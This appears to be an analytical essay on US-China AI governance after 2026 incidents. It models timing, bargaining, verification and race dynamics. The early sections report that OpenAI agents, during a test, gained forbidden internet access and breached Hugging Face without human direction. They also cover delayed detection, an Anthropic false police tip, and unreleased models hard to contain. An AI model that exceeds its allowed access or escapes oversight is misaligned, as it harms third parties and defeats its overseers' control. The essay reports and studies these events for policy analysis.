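These incidents were easy to attribute to AI because the developers admitted to them, but they were harder to interpret. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the test instructions said, since badly written instructions could explain some of the behavior. They also ask whether incidents at two leading companies within weeks of each other were a coincidence or show that models have reached a dangerous level of ability. A skeptic could reasonably say that OpenAI had asked its models to hack and removed the safeguards that would have stopped them, but OpenAI says no human directed the break-ins.

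OpenAI itself was slow to recognize the warning. One of its agents first gained forbidden internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some such access around that time. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, which the company treated as a security problem. It fixed what it found and resumed testing. Its monitoring flagged suspicious activity again only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the company had the records and the expertise but failed for weeks to recognize how serious the signs were.

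Researchers had long thought such behavior possible, so the July incidents surprised them less than they surprised the public. Nobody died, and OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. The incidents drew mixed support for restraint. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said safety required "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

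The breach also led to arguments about China. Hugging Face first tried to investigate it with leading models such as Anthropic's Fable 5, but their safety restrictions could not distinguish defense from attack. The company then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Someone could conclude that American models have too many safeguards, which is nearly the opposite of what people who hope such incidents will serve as warnings want the public to learn.

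### How American officials responded

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the breach. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. The sponsors could move quickly because they already had a draft. It is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

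The bill would require developers to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or a loss of control, and only if they happened outside "structured testing". OpenAI's models broke out during a test, so the company could have argued that the rule did not cover the incident the sponsors were citing.

On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records, as Mack (2026) reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to the company the same day to ask for a briefing. Members of a Senate subcommittee sent it questions in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

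Formal investigations followed. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, by which time the Federal Trade Commission was also looking into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). California then sued, alleging that weak safeguards and monitoring had let the agents reach outside systems (News Made Clear, 16 November 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach*).

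Officials of both parties pursued the matter for four months, and their measures became tougher. But consumer protection cases concern how one company behaved, and the penalties or promises they can end in would not set a national limit on how powerful a model may be.

In August, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun human understanding and control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing it. By September, the letter had more than 1,300 signers and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter did not specify how development would be paced, which made it easier to sign but gave legislators no specific proposal to vote on.

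Both companies slowed down a little after the July incidents, pausing training on new models and largely restarting once they had strengthened their safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI had promised stricter alignment requirements in August, so this is the best evidence that the summer's events changed what a company was willing to release. But the delay was short. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

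### The bills of December

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

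The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, responds most directly to the events of the summer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin at the end of 2028.

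A law like the SAFE AI Act would also give a president much of the authority needed to hold American companies to an international commitment. By early December, none of the three bills had become law, Congress had passed no binding law in response to the incidents, and neither the United States nor China had limited AI training. Trump, who would have to sign any bill, says he will not allow robust regulation. In the autumn he offered developers a self-regulatory safety framework instead.

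The administration had acted in secret before the July disclosures. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes as de facto licensing. The government also used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. So officials who distrust regulation will restrict a model if its abilities alarm them. But a secret, voluntary arrangement gives Beijing little to rely on, and the think tank reports that this one exempts Chinese models that anyone can download.

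### Did the incidents cause the talks with China?

Bessent proposed the incident channel on 20 September, but most of the pieces were in place before OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, so the breach may not have led to the proposal.

Xi and his foreign minister supported an emergency channel for AI when they met American officials in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Four people who attended said the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. By August 2025, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, had published a proposal for an AI hotline. In one of its scenarios, a foreign company's AI behaves strangely and the two governments have only minutes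 to respond.

A new model revived the official talks. Anthropic introduced Mythos in the spring of 2026, and officials and companies saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that shared alarm about it had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing. China also floated a formal dialogue with Bessent leading the American side, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Some American senators were open to it. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that "some kind of international agreement" was needed on the parameters.

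Mythos alarmed governments because of what it could do, even though it had not escaped or attacked anyone. China had an additional reason to worry because Anthropic had excluded the country from early access. Mythos was mainly a warning that people would use AI as a weapon, while the July incidents were a warning that AI would act without orders.

Some evidence suggests that the July incidents also mattered. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi paid little attention to the AI race at their May summit. By 14 September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress thinks the shock of the incidents "no doubt" helped bring the leaders to the subject. In May, American officials had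 not decided what form a channel would take, but Bessent's September proposal was specifically about reporting incidents.

Other evidence suggests that the talks had causes other than the incidents. In late August Bessent previewed an agenda about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which is again a fear of misuse. On 8 September he ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race. This explanation and the think tank's both suit the people who gave them, since the think tank wanted talks about loss of control and Chinese commentators wanted to show that Beijing was negotiating from strength.

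The incidents could have made an agreement more likely without being necessary for it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the two governments had a 50% chance of agreeing on a channel by the end of September without the incidents and a 70% chance with them. Of every 70 cases in which they agreed, 50 would have happened without the incidents, so the chance that the incidents were necessary would be 20 in 70, or about 29%. Given how much was already under way in May, a chance well below half seems reasonable. The incidents more likely moved the subject up the agenda and influenced what the channel was for.

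### Preparing to act on the next warning

Security specialists told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a sign of lost control. They also doubted that an operator could notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior. Of those surveyed, 26% thought this would be difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was set up. In the survey's foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that specialists still disagree about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

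Most proposals for filling this gap concern communication between governments. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modeled on an existing agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

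The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to agree in advance on what counts as a "genuine security threat" from AI, rather than ordinary commercial competition. Chinese state television had proposed the same distinction. The definition could start narrow and expand later. Without an agreed definition, each side can dismiss the other's alarm as a tactic. The think tank also suggested that American officials begin by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face breach and taking questions. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the breach the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. A briefing on it might persuade Chinese officials more than another speech about human control, because a government that only wanted to slow its rival would have little reason to expose an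 American failure.

None of this would help if the developer did not know that anything was wrong. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the first forbidden internet access and the alert that led the company to the breach, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false police tip. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask how to monitor AI agents continuously, and what a standard disclosure should contain, because the companies' reports varied so much in detail and rigor. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside the companies, and they might notice problems sooner. Without earlier detection, a hotline between Washington and Beijing can carry a warning only weeks after the event.

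## Does political attention arrive only after one country has pulled ahead?

The argument that low salience blocks early bargains ends with a claim about timing: attention rises only once one country already has a lead. The claim compares two dates. Let A be the month when enough decision-makers care about transformative AI to accept a costly deal, N the number of months they need to negotiate it, and L the month when one country's lead becomes too large for the other to recover. An early bargain is possible only if

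A + N < L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is enough political attention to start talks in month 18, the talks take 12 months, and other countries can no longer catch up with the leader from month 30. The treaty would be ready just as the leader stopped needing it. If a warning event drew that attention in month 10, the treaty would be ready in month 22, with 8 months to spare. Negotiators who began with a prepared draft and finished in 4 months would gain the same 8 months without a warning event.

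Having enough time does not guarantee a deal, because governments can still refuse each other's terms.

### How long would an agreement take?

In 2023 one forecaster estimated that, once policymakers were alarmed enough to consider extreme measures, the United States and China would need about four years to agree on limits to dangerous training runs. Another forecaster initially guessed one to two years, with an agreement in principle coming early and the details later, but then adopted the four-year estimate because the first forecaster had studied the question in more depth.

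After concluding the agreement, governments would also need time to implement it. The first forecaster gave a 70% chance that it would take effect within six months. The second thought full oversight might take another six to twelve months, or one to three months if companies had already started cooperating. These are personal judgments that history supports only loosely. After past crises, governments agreed on simple reporting duties within months but often took years to agree on anything more demanding.

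The table applies these estimates to the invented example, in which the lead becomes unrecoverable in month 30. The third row adds six months for the treaty to take effect and six for inspections to start.

| Case | Attention suffices | Time needed | Treaty ready | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning event | Month 18 | 12 months | Month 30 | None |
| Warning event | Month 10 | 12 months | Month 22 | 8 months |
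| Warning event, counting the start of inspections | Month 10 | 24 months | Month 34 | 4 months late |
| Warning event, four years of talks | Month 10 | 48 months | Month 58 | 28 months late |

An early warning therefore helps only if the talks are short. If they took four years, there would have to be enough political attention to start them 18 months before the example begins.

The deadline for an agreement could also come before anyone has a decisive lead. The second forecaster thought it 60% to 80% likely that societies would become too dependent on advanced AI to restrict it, perhaps two years before transformative AI arrived. Overall, this forecaster saw at least a 40% chance that an agreement could come in time.

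A government that ran out of time could still accept its rival's lead, or try to prevent it with sanctions, sabotage or force.

### Why attention might come with the lead

Most people don't believe in a new ability until they have seen it work, and by then somebody already has it. For example, the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos helped revive the talks between Washington and Beijing, but it also gave the United States a lead in cyberweapons, since China had no early access to the model.

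Secrecy could delay attention further, since legislators mostly judge AI by the products they can see. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Employees were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

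If the companies kept their best models for internal use, the public would see less and less of what AI could do. The gap between countries would also be harder to measure. Suppose Chinese public models trail American public models by 4 months, American companies hold their best models back for 6 months, and Chinese companies hold theirs back for 1 month. The real gap would be 9 months (4 + 6 − 1). These numbers are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows how long they hold models back or how much stronger the unreleased ones are.

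But secrecy has done little so far to keep AI advances from public notice. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and Mills notes that unreleased models were also responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Much of what alarmed people in 2026 came from models they could not use. Companies want credit for their discoveries, and escaped agents leave traces on other people's computers, so outsiders tend to learn of a hidden lead before long, though they may still underestimate its size.

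### The atomic bomb

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the Allied atomic bomb project. He expected Soviet scientists to build a bomb too, so he thought any American monopoly would be short. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project and open talks on international control. He wanted them to do this before the bomb was finished, while the three countries were still allies, because the same offer would look like a threat once one of them had the weapon. In a memorandum to Roosevelt that July, he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

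Churchill met Bohr in May and dismissed the idea. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but in September he and Churchill signed a note that rejected disclosure and called for enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, so approaching him would have revealed less than they thought.

This early bargain failed even though Roosevelt and Churchill, who made the decision, gave the bomb very high priority. They seem to have refused it because they expected to be ahead and wanted to keep the advantage.

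Nobody else could press them, because the project was secret. Even Harry Truman learned its purpose only after he succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945. The public found out on 6 August, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. People learned on the same day that the bomb existed and that only one country had it, as the timing claim predicts.

Some scientists had tried to bring that moment forward. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it in war. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control required. The committee thought other countries could overcome the American head start in three or four years. A panel that included Robert Oppenheimer,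 the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told the government that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

In June 1946, while the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for controlling them. This offer counts against a simple version of the timing claim, in which a country with a monopoly would offer nothing. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of nuclear work everywhere, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy its bombs first. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union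 and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect.

The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan was one of the main obstacles to agreement. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own program while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to make them. Accepting would have meant trusting the United States to give up its lead later, which is a commitment problem.

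The negotiators had time, since the first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and close to the Chicago scientists' forecast. The bomb is therefore good evidence that public attention can arrive at the same time as a lead, but weaker evidence that earlier attention would have produced a deal. Stalin might also have refused an approach in 1944, though he would have had less reason to treat it as an ultimatum.

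The American nuclear lead was also temporary. The superpowers agreed on the partial test ban in 1963 and the missile freeze in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up or nearly caught up. Late attention therefore did not rule out a bargain over nuclear weapons, and it would rule one out for AI only if a lead in AI lasted much longer than the nuclear lead did.

### How large was the gap in 2026?

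The best evidence that political attention can arrive before one country pulls ahead comes from 2026, when public worry rose and talks opened while Chinese and American models were close. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had "all but erased" the American lead. The article cited only one kind of test for this, which measured how well models program the parts of a website that users see.

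China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports the latest overall figure, an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind in performance, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. China Daily is state-run, but the estimate is Bloomberg's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that the gap had nearly closed, and China Daily gives the report's March figure as 2.7%. The two series clearly measure different things, since Bloomberg's estimate two months later was 9%.

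Government testers found larger gaps. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of its nine tests used questions that developers could not have trained on. UK AISI, its British counterpart, found in July that the best downloadable model at the time, the Chinese GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months. A year earlier, UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for downloadable models.

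Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its reputation suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. In another test, on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. The strongest American models did so 20 times on average.

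These results are compatible. When most leading models score near the top of a test, a difference of a few points can represent months of progress, and a model can match its rivals at building websites while lagging in cyberattacks. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14, according to the research group Epoch AI. A fair summary is that American public models lead by about half a year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after the October estimate, so the 3% figure may already be out of date.

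A lead of half a year is well short of the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks would be overwhelming. If the public figures are roughly right, Trump and Xi agreed to their AI dialogue before either country had a decisive lead, so political attention can come earlier than the claim allows. The claim could still be true for more demanding agreements. The attention of 2026 was enough for a dialogue and an incident channel, which require little from either country, but we don't yet have evidence that attention will be sufficient for a training cap before one country has a decisive lead.

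### The gap may be about to widen

Public scores also don't show differences in resources. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation last year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Neither is one of China's largest technology firms, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the United States and China. But it suggests that some Chinese companies have kept up by using scarce chips more efficiently, and that American companies have more room to scale up.

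Two American measures are making it harder for Chinese AI companies to keep up. The first is the rule of 19 November that restricts Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centers. The second is the safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic have built against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say both are slowing Chinese companies. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may not manage it until 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

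So political attention can widen a lead. Washington tightened chip controls the same autumn it opened safety talks. In terms of the condition above, the controls may be bringing L closer, while the talks are meant to use the time before it.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap between American and Chinese models that matters for any slowdown is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that depends on the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation. If the second part is large, Chinese progress would also slow when American progress did, and the United States could pause for longer than the current gap suggests. The same reasoning makes hidden models more worrying for Beijing. Chinese developers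 cannot distill a model that they cannot query, so the gap might widen more if American companies kept their best models internal than it would under an export rule.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

A small gap is useful to negotiators because it leaves the winner in doubt. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for early bargaining can also show how the room for a deal shrinks. Suppose again that a country values a share of the future at its square root. A country with a chance w of winning everything would accept any guaranteed share above w². Its rival, with a chance of 1 − w, would accept any share above (1 − w)². What remains for them to bargain over is

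1 − w² − (1 − w)² = 2w(1 − w)

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | about 90% | under 1% | about 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | nothing |

The room for a deal is greatest when the race is even, shrinks gradually as one country pulls ahead, and disappears when the result is certain. A modest lead therefore still leaves a chance of a deal.

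The table assumes that both countries agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each demands at least 49%, and only 2% is left to bargain over. If each puts its chance at 75%, their minimum demands add up to more than 100%. Doubt about who will win therefore helps only when both sides feel it, and two overconfident governments can fail to agree even when neither is ahead. Hidden models make this more likely, because each government knows about its own secret progress but has to guess at the other's. The calculation also leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which would give both sides more reason to settle.

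In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the riskiest because governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. A state that cannot tell a defensive measure from an offensive one assumes the worst and responds in kind, and it may decide to strike before it falls behind. The superpowers faced this problem between 1945 and 1962, in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Progress in AI is harder to track than nuclear missiles, which could be counted, because the important advances are in software and private data centers.

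Kreps and the bargaining argument address different kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about who will win later makes a guaranteed share attractive to both sides, while not knowing what the rival has today encourages both overconfidence and panic. Conditions for a deal would be best if the race were open and each side had good information about where the other stood. In the autumn of 2026 the race was open, but the sides had rather little of that information.

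Kreps proposes moving to AGI quickly and openly to shorten the ambiguous period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage objects that speed is the problem, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety. A faster race would also give governments less time to reach an agreement. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would give openness decades to work, but most of the security specialists surveyed in 2026 expected it much sooner.

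This openness does not require faster development, though. Kreps assumes only that rivals can see some signs of progress, such as published test results and how much computation developers use. If governments exchanged that information, it would correct some of the overconfidence that makes their demands incompatible.

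## Would more political attention be enough for a deal?

Roosevelt and Churchill made the atomic bomb a top priority, and they still turned down Bohr's proposal for an early bargain. Perhaps early agreements fail mainly because rivals distrust each other or do not want limits. If so, making voters and senators care about AI would change little. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take roughly this view. They think checking compliance with an AI agreement would expose so many secrets that governments would refuse "regardless of political conditions".

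Some accounts from China also point to distrust. A column in Jewish World Review cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The columnist concludes that Chinese officials take the risks seriously but suspect that "AI safety" is another name for holding China back. Scientists' papers are weak evidence of what officials believe, but the suspicion is real. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American visitor recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how slowly Washington and Moscow had learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets.

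### A promise that nobody can enforce

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both would be better off settling. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one would have a reason to break it later. He compares the two sides to gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise. States often keep their word because they will need to make deals again, but this doesn't help the gunslingers, because one who trusts wrongly is killed and there are no later deals.

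A shift in power can cause the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries divide 10 units a year for ten years. If they went to war, each would lose 10 units and the winner would take everything from then on. Today each has an even chance of winning, so a war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either country, and both would prefer an even split worth 50. But country A's chance of winning will rise to 80% after the first year. With 90 units left, a war would then be worth only 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8 to country B, so A could offer B 8 units and keep the other 82. Even if A gave B all 10 units in the first year, B would end with 18. B does better by attacking now, which is worth 40, because A cannot bind itself to keep the even split once it is stronger.

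The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to superintelligence. A country with a decisive advantage could ignore every treaty it had signed, because nobody could punish it. This weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for bargaining early, because a promised share of the future is worth having only if the winner hands it over.

Fearon himself doubts that AI would give anyone such an advantage over a nuclear-armed state. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country able to destroy some of an invader's cities would remain dangerous to invade, whatever drones the invader had. Even perfect missile defense would not stop bombs that agents had smuggled in beforehand. A disarming first strike would also need a great many things to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it. If Fearon is right, the weaker side keeps some power to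 punish a broken promise. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that expected its rival to become unbeatable would face the commitment problem even if it were wrong.

### Can inspectors see enough?

Under a cap on training, if neither side builds superintelligence, neither has to trust the other to keep a promise to share. The remaining danger is that one side trains in secret, and inspections can reduce it.

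Vaynman and Volpe think inspections will not work for AI in general. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's other forces. Military and civilian AI look nearly identical and run throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who saw enough to rule out cheating would also see industrial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That would not limit the size of training runs.

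In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman draw on Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work but reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. A project to build it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see, and nobody's economy would yet depend on the result. A government could also keep its military AI out of the buildings inspectors visit. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computation. Training methods are improving quickly, so the argument favors an early agreement on inspections, while the large data centers are still necessary.

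Inspections do not have to be perfect. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose security processors on AI chips that could prove which rules a chip had followed. They also calculate when a government would cheat. Let U be the value of winning the race, measured against a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. Let d be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first country to cheat goes on to win. Cheating does not pay if

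U × (1 − d) × w < 1

With U = 1.5 and d = 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than about a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection would keep that chance closer to 50%, since the other side could start racing almost at once. If slow detection raised it to 90%, the agreement would still hold as long as both governments put d, the chance of catastrophe, above about 26%, so belief in the danger can make up for weak inspections.

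The result depends heavily on U. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement and d is still 10%, a 56% chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie also treat losing to a rival as no better than extinction, which they acknowledge is unrealistic and may make cheating look less tempting than it is.

### When would both countries choose to pause?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. The term appears in the title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The 2026 online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* shows how belief in catastrophe can change the game. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A country that races alone gains W, unless it loses control of its AI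 and suffers a loss of D. Racing alone becomes worse than pausing once the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + D). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a fuller version. Two countries each choose once, to race or to pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Losing control is ruinous for both countries. A country that pauses takes no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe costs each country C. Racing improves a country's odds of winning, to about 82% under the paper's formulas if an equally matched rival pauses.

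A mutual pause is in each country's interest when C is high enough. The table gives the thresholds that the formulas produce for equally matched countries. Between the two thresholds, each country will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little doubt that superintelligence is possible | 1.6 | 8.9 |
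| Winner takes all, more doubt | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little doubt | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The 1.6 threshold is fairly modest. It requires a government to consider the step from losing the race to catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as the step from winning to losing. A government that thinks human extinction is much worse than Chinese or American dominance would easily meet this threshold.

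In this model, a country with a lead accepts a mutual pause more readily than the country behind. If the leader would win 80% of the time when both make the same choice, it accepts a pause at almost any C, while the other country accepts only when C is above about 3.1. But a "pause" here means slower, perfectly safe development that one country still wins, so the leader keeps its 80% chance. A treaty that barred superintelligence for decades would take away that chance of winning, so I would not expect a leading country to accept it so readily.

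The paper cites expert warnings, polls and the creation of government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. But its model leaves out domestic politics, and a president or senator may count only part of that harm. Suppose a catastrophe would be 10 times as bad for a country as a safe win would be good. In the table's first situation, the decision-maker would choose as follows.

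| Weight given to catastrophe | Cost as the decision-maker counts it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | Pause, whatever the rival does |
| Half | 5 | Pause if the rival can be trusted to pause |
| One-tenth | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |

These weights are invented, but they show how low salience relates to distrust. At a weight of one-tenth, inspections are irrelevant because the government would race even against a rival it trusted completely. At one-half, inspections determine whether it races. More attention can move a government from the bottom row to the middle one, where it still needs some reason to trust the other side.

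Attention also has to rise in both countries. If one government gave catastrophe full weight and the other gave it one-tenth, the first would pause alone and the second would race with an 82% chance of winning. The paper leaves unequal beliefs for later work, along with repeated moves and a third option of racing more carefully. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does extend a race model to risks that accumulate, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

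### If both sides understood the danger

People who want to race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, racing would be disastrous. Rivals might attack before the project was finished, or the project might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if the project succeeded, a few people would gain enough power to overthrow their own democracy. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected a rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

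In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If one country races while the other holds back, the first gets 2 and the other gets 0. For a government that thinks its rival will comply with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above about 11%. That is why they think verification could be "far from perfect". But this low threshold depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a government would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would comply.

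A well-informed government could still race to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement would help by lowering the chance that China builds it, which more information about the dangers of AI would not do on its own.

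In his 1995 article, Fearon thought it "farfetched" that two states would fail to cooperate if trust of this kind were their only problem, because they could simply talk. Washington and Beijing have talked and have not agreed to limit training, so they must have another problem. It could be the commitment problem, or leaders may not share the awareness that Katzke and Futerman assume. Katzke and Futerman call political will a bigger barrier than technical means, but they do not explain how a government acquires it, or what happens if a leader has it and 34 senators, enough to block a treaty, lack it.

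### Should governments prepare to react instead?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the events of 2026, Leicht argues that meaningful agreement before transformative AI arrives is nearly impossible. He writes that the United States wants little from other countries on AI because it could regulate its own companies whenever it chose. Both great powers guard their models closely, which makes inspections difficult, and smaller countries have neither leverage nor expertise.

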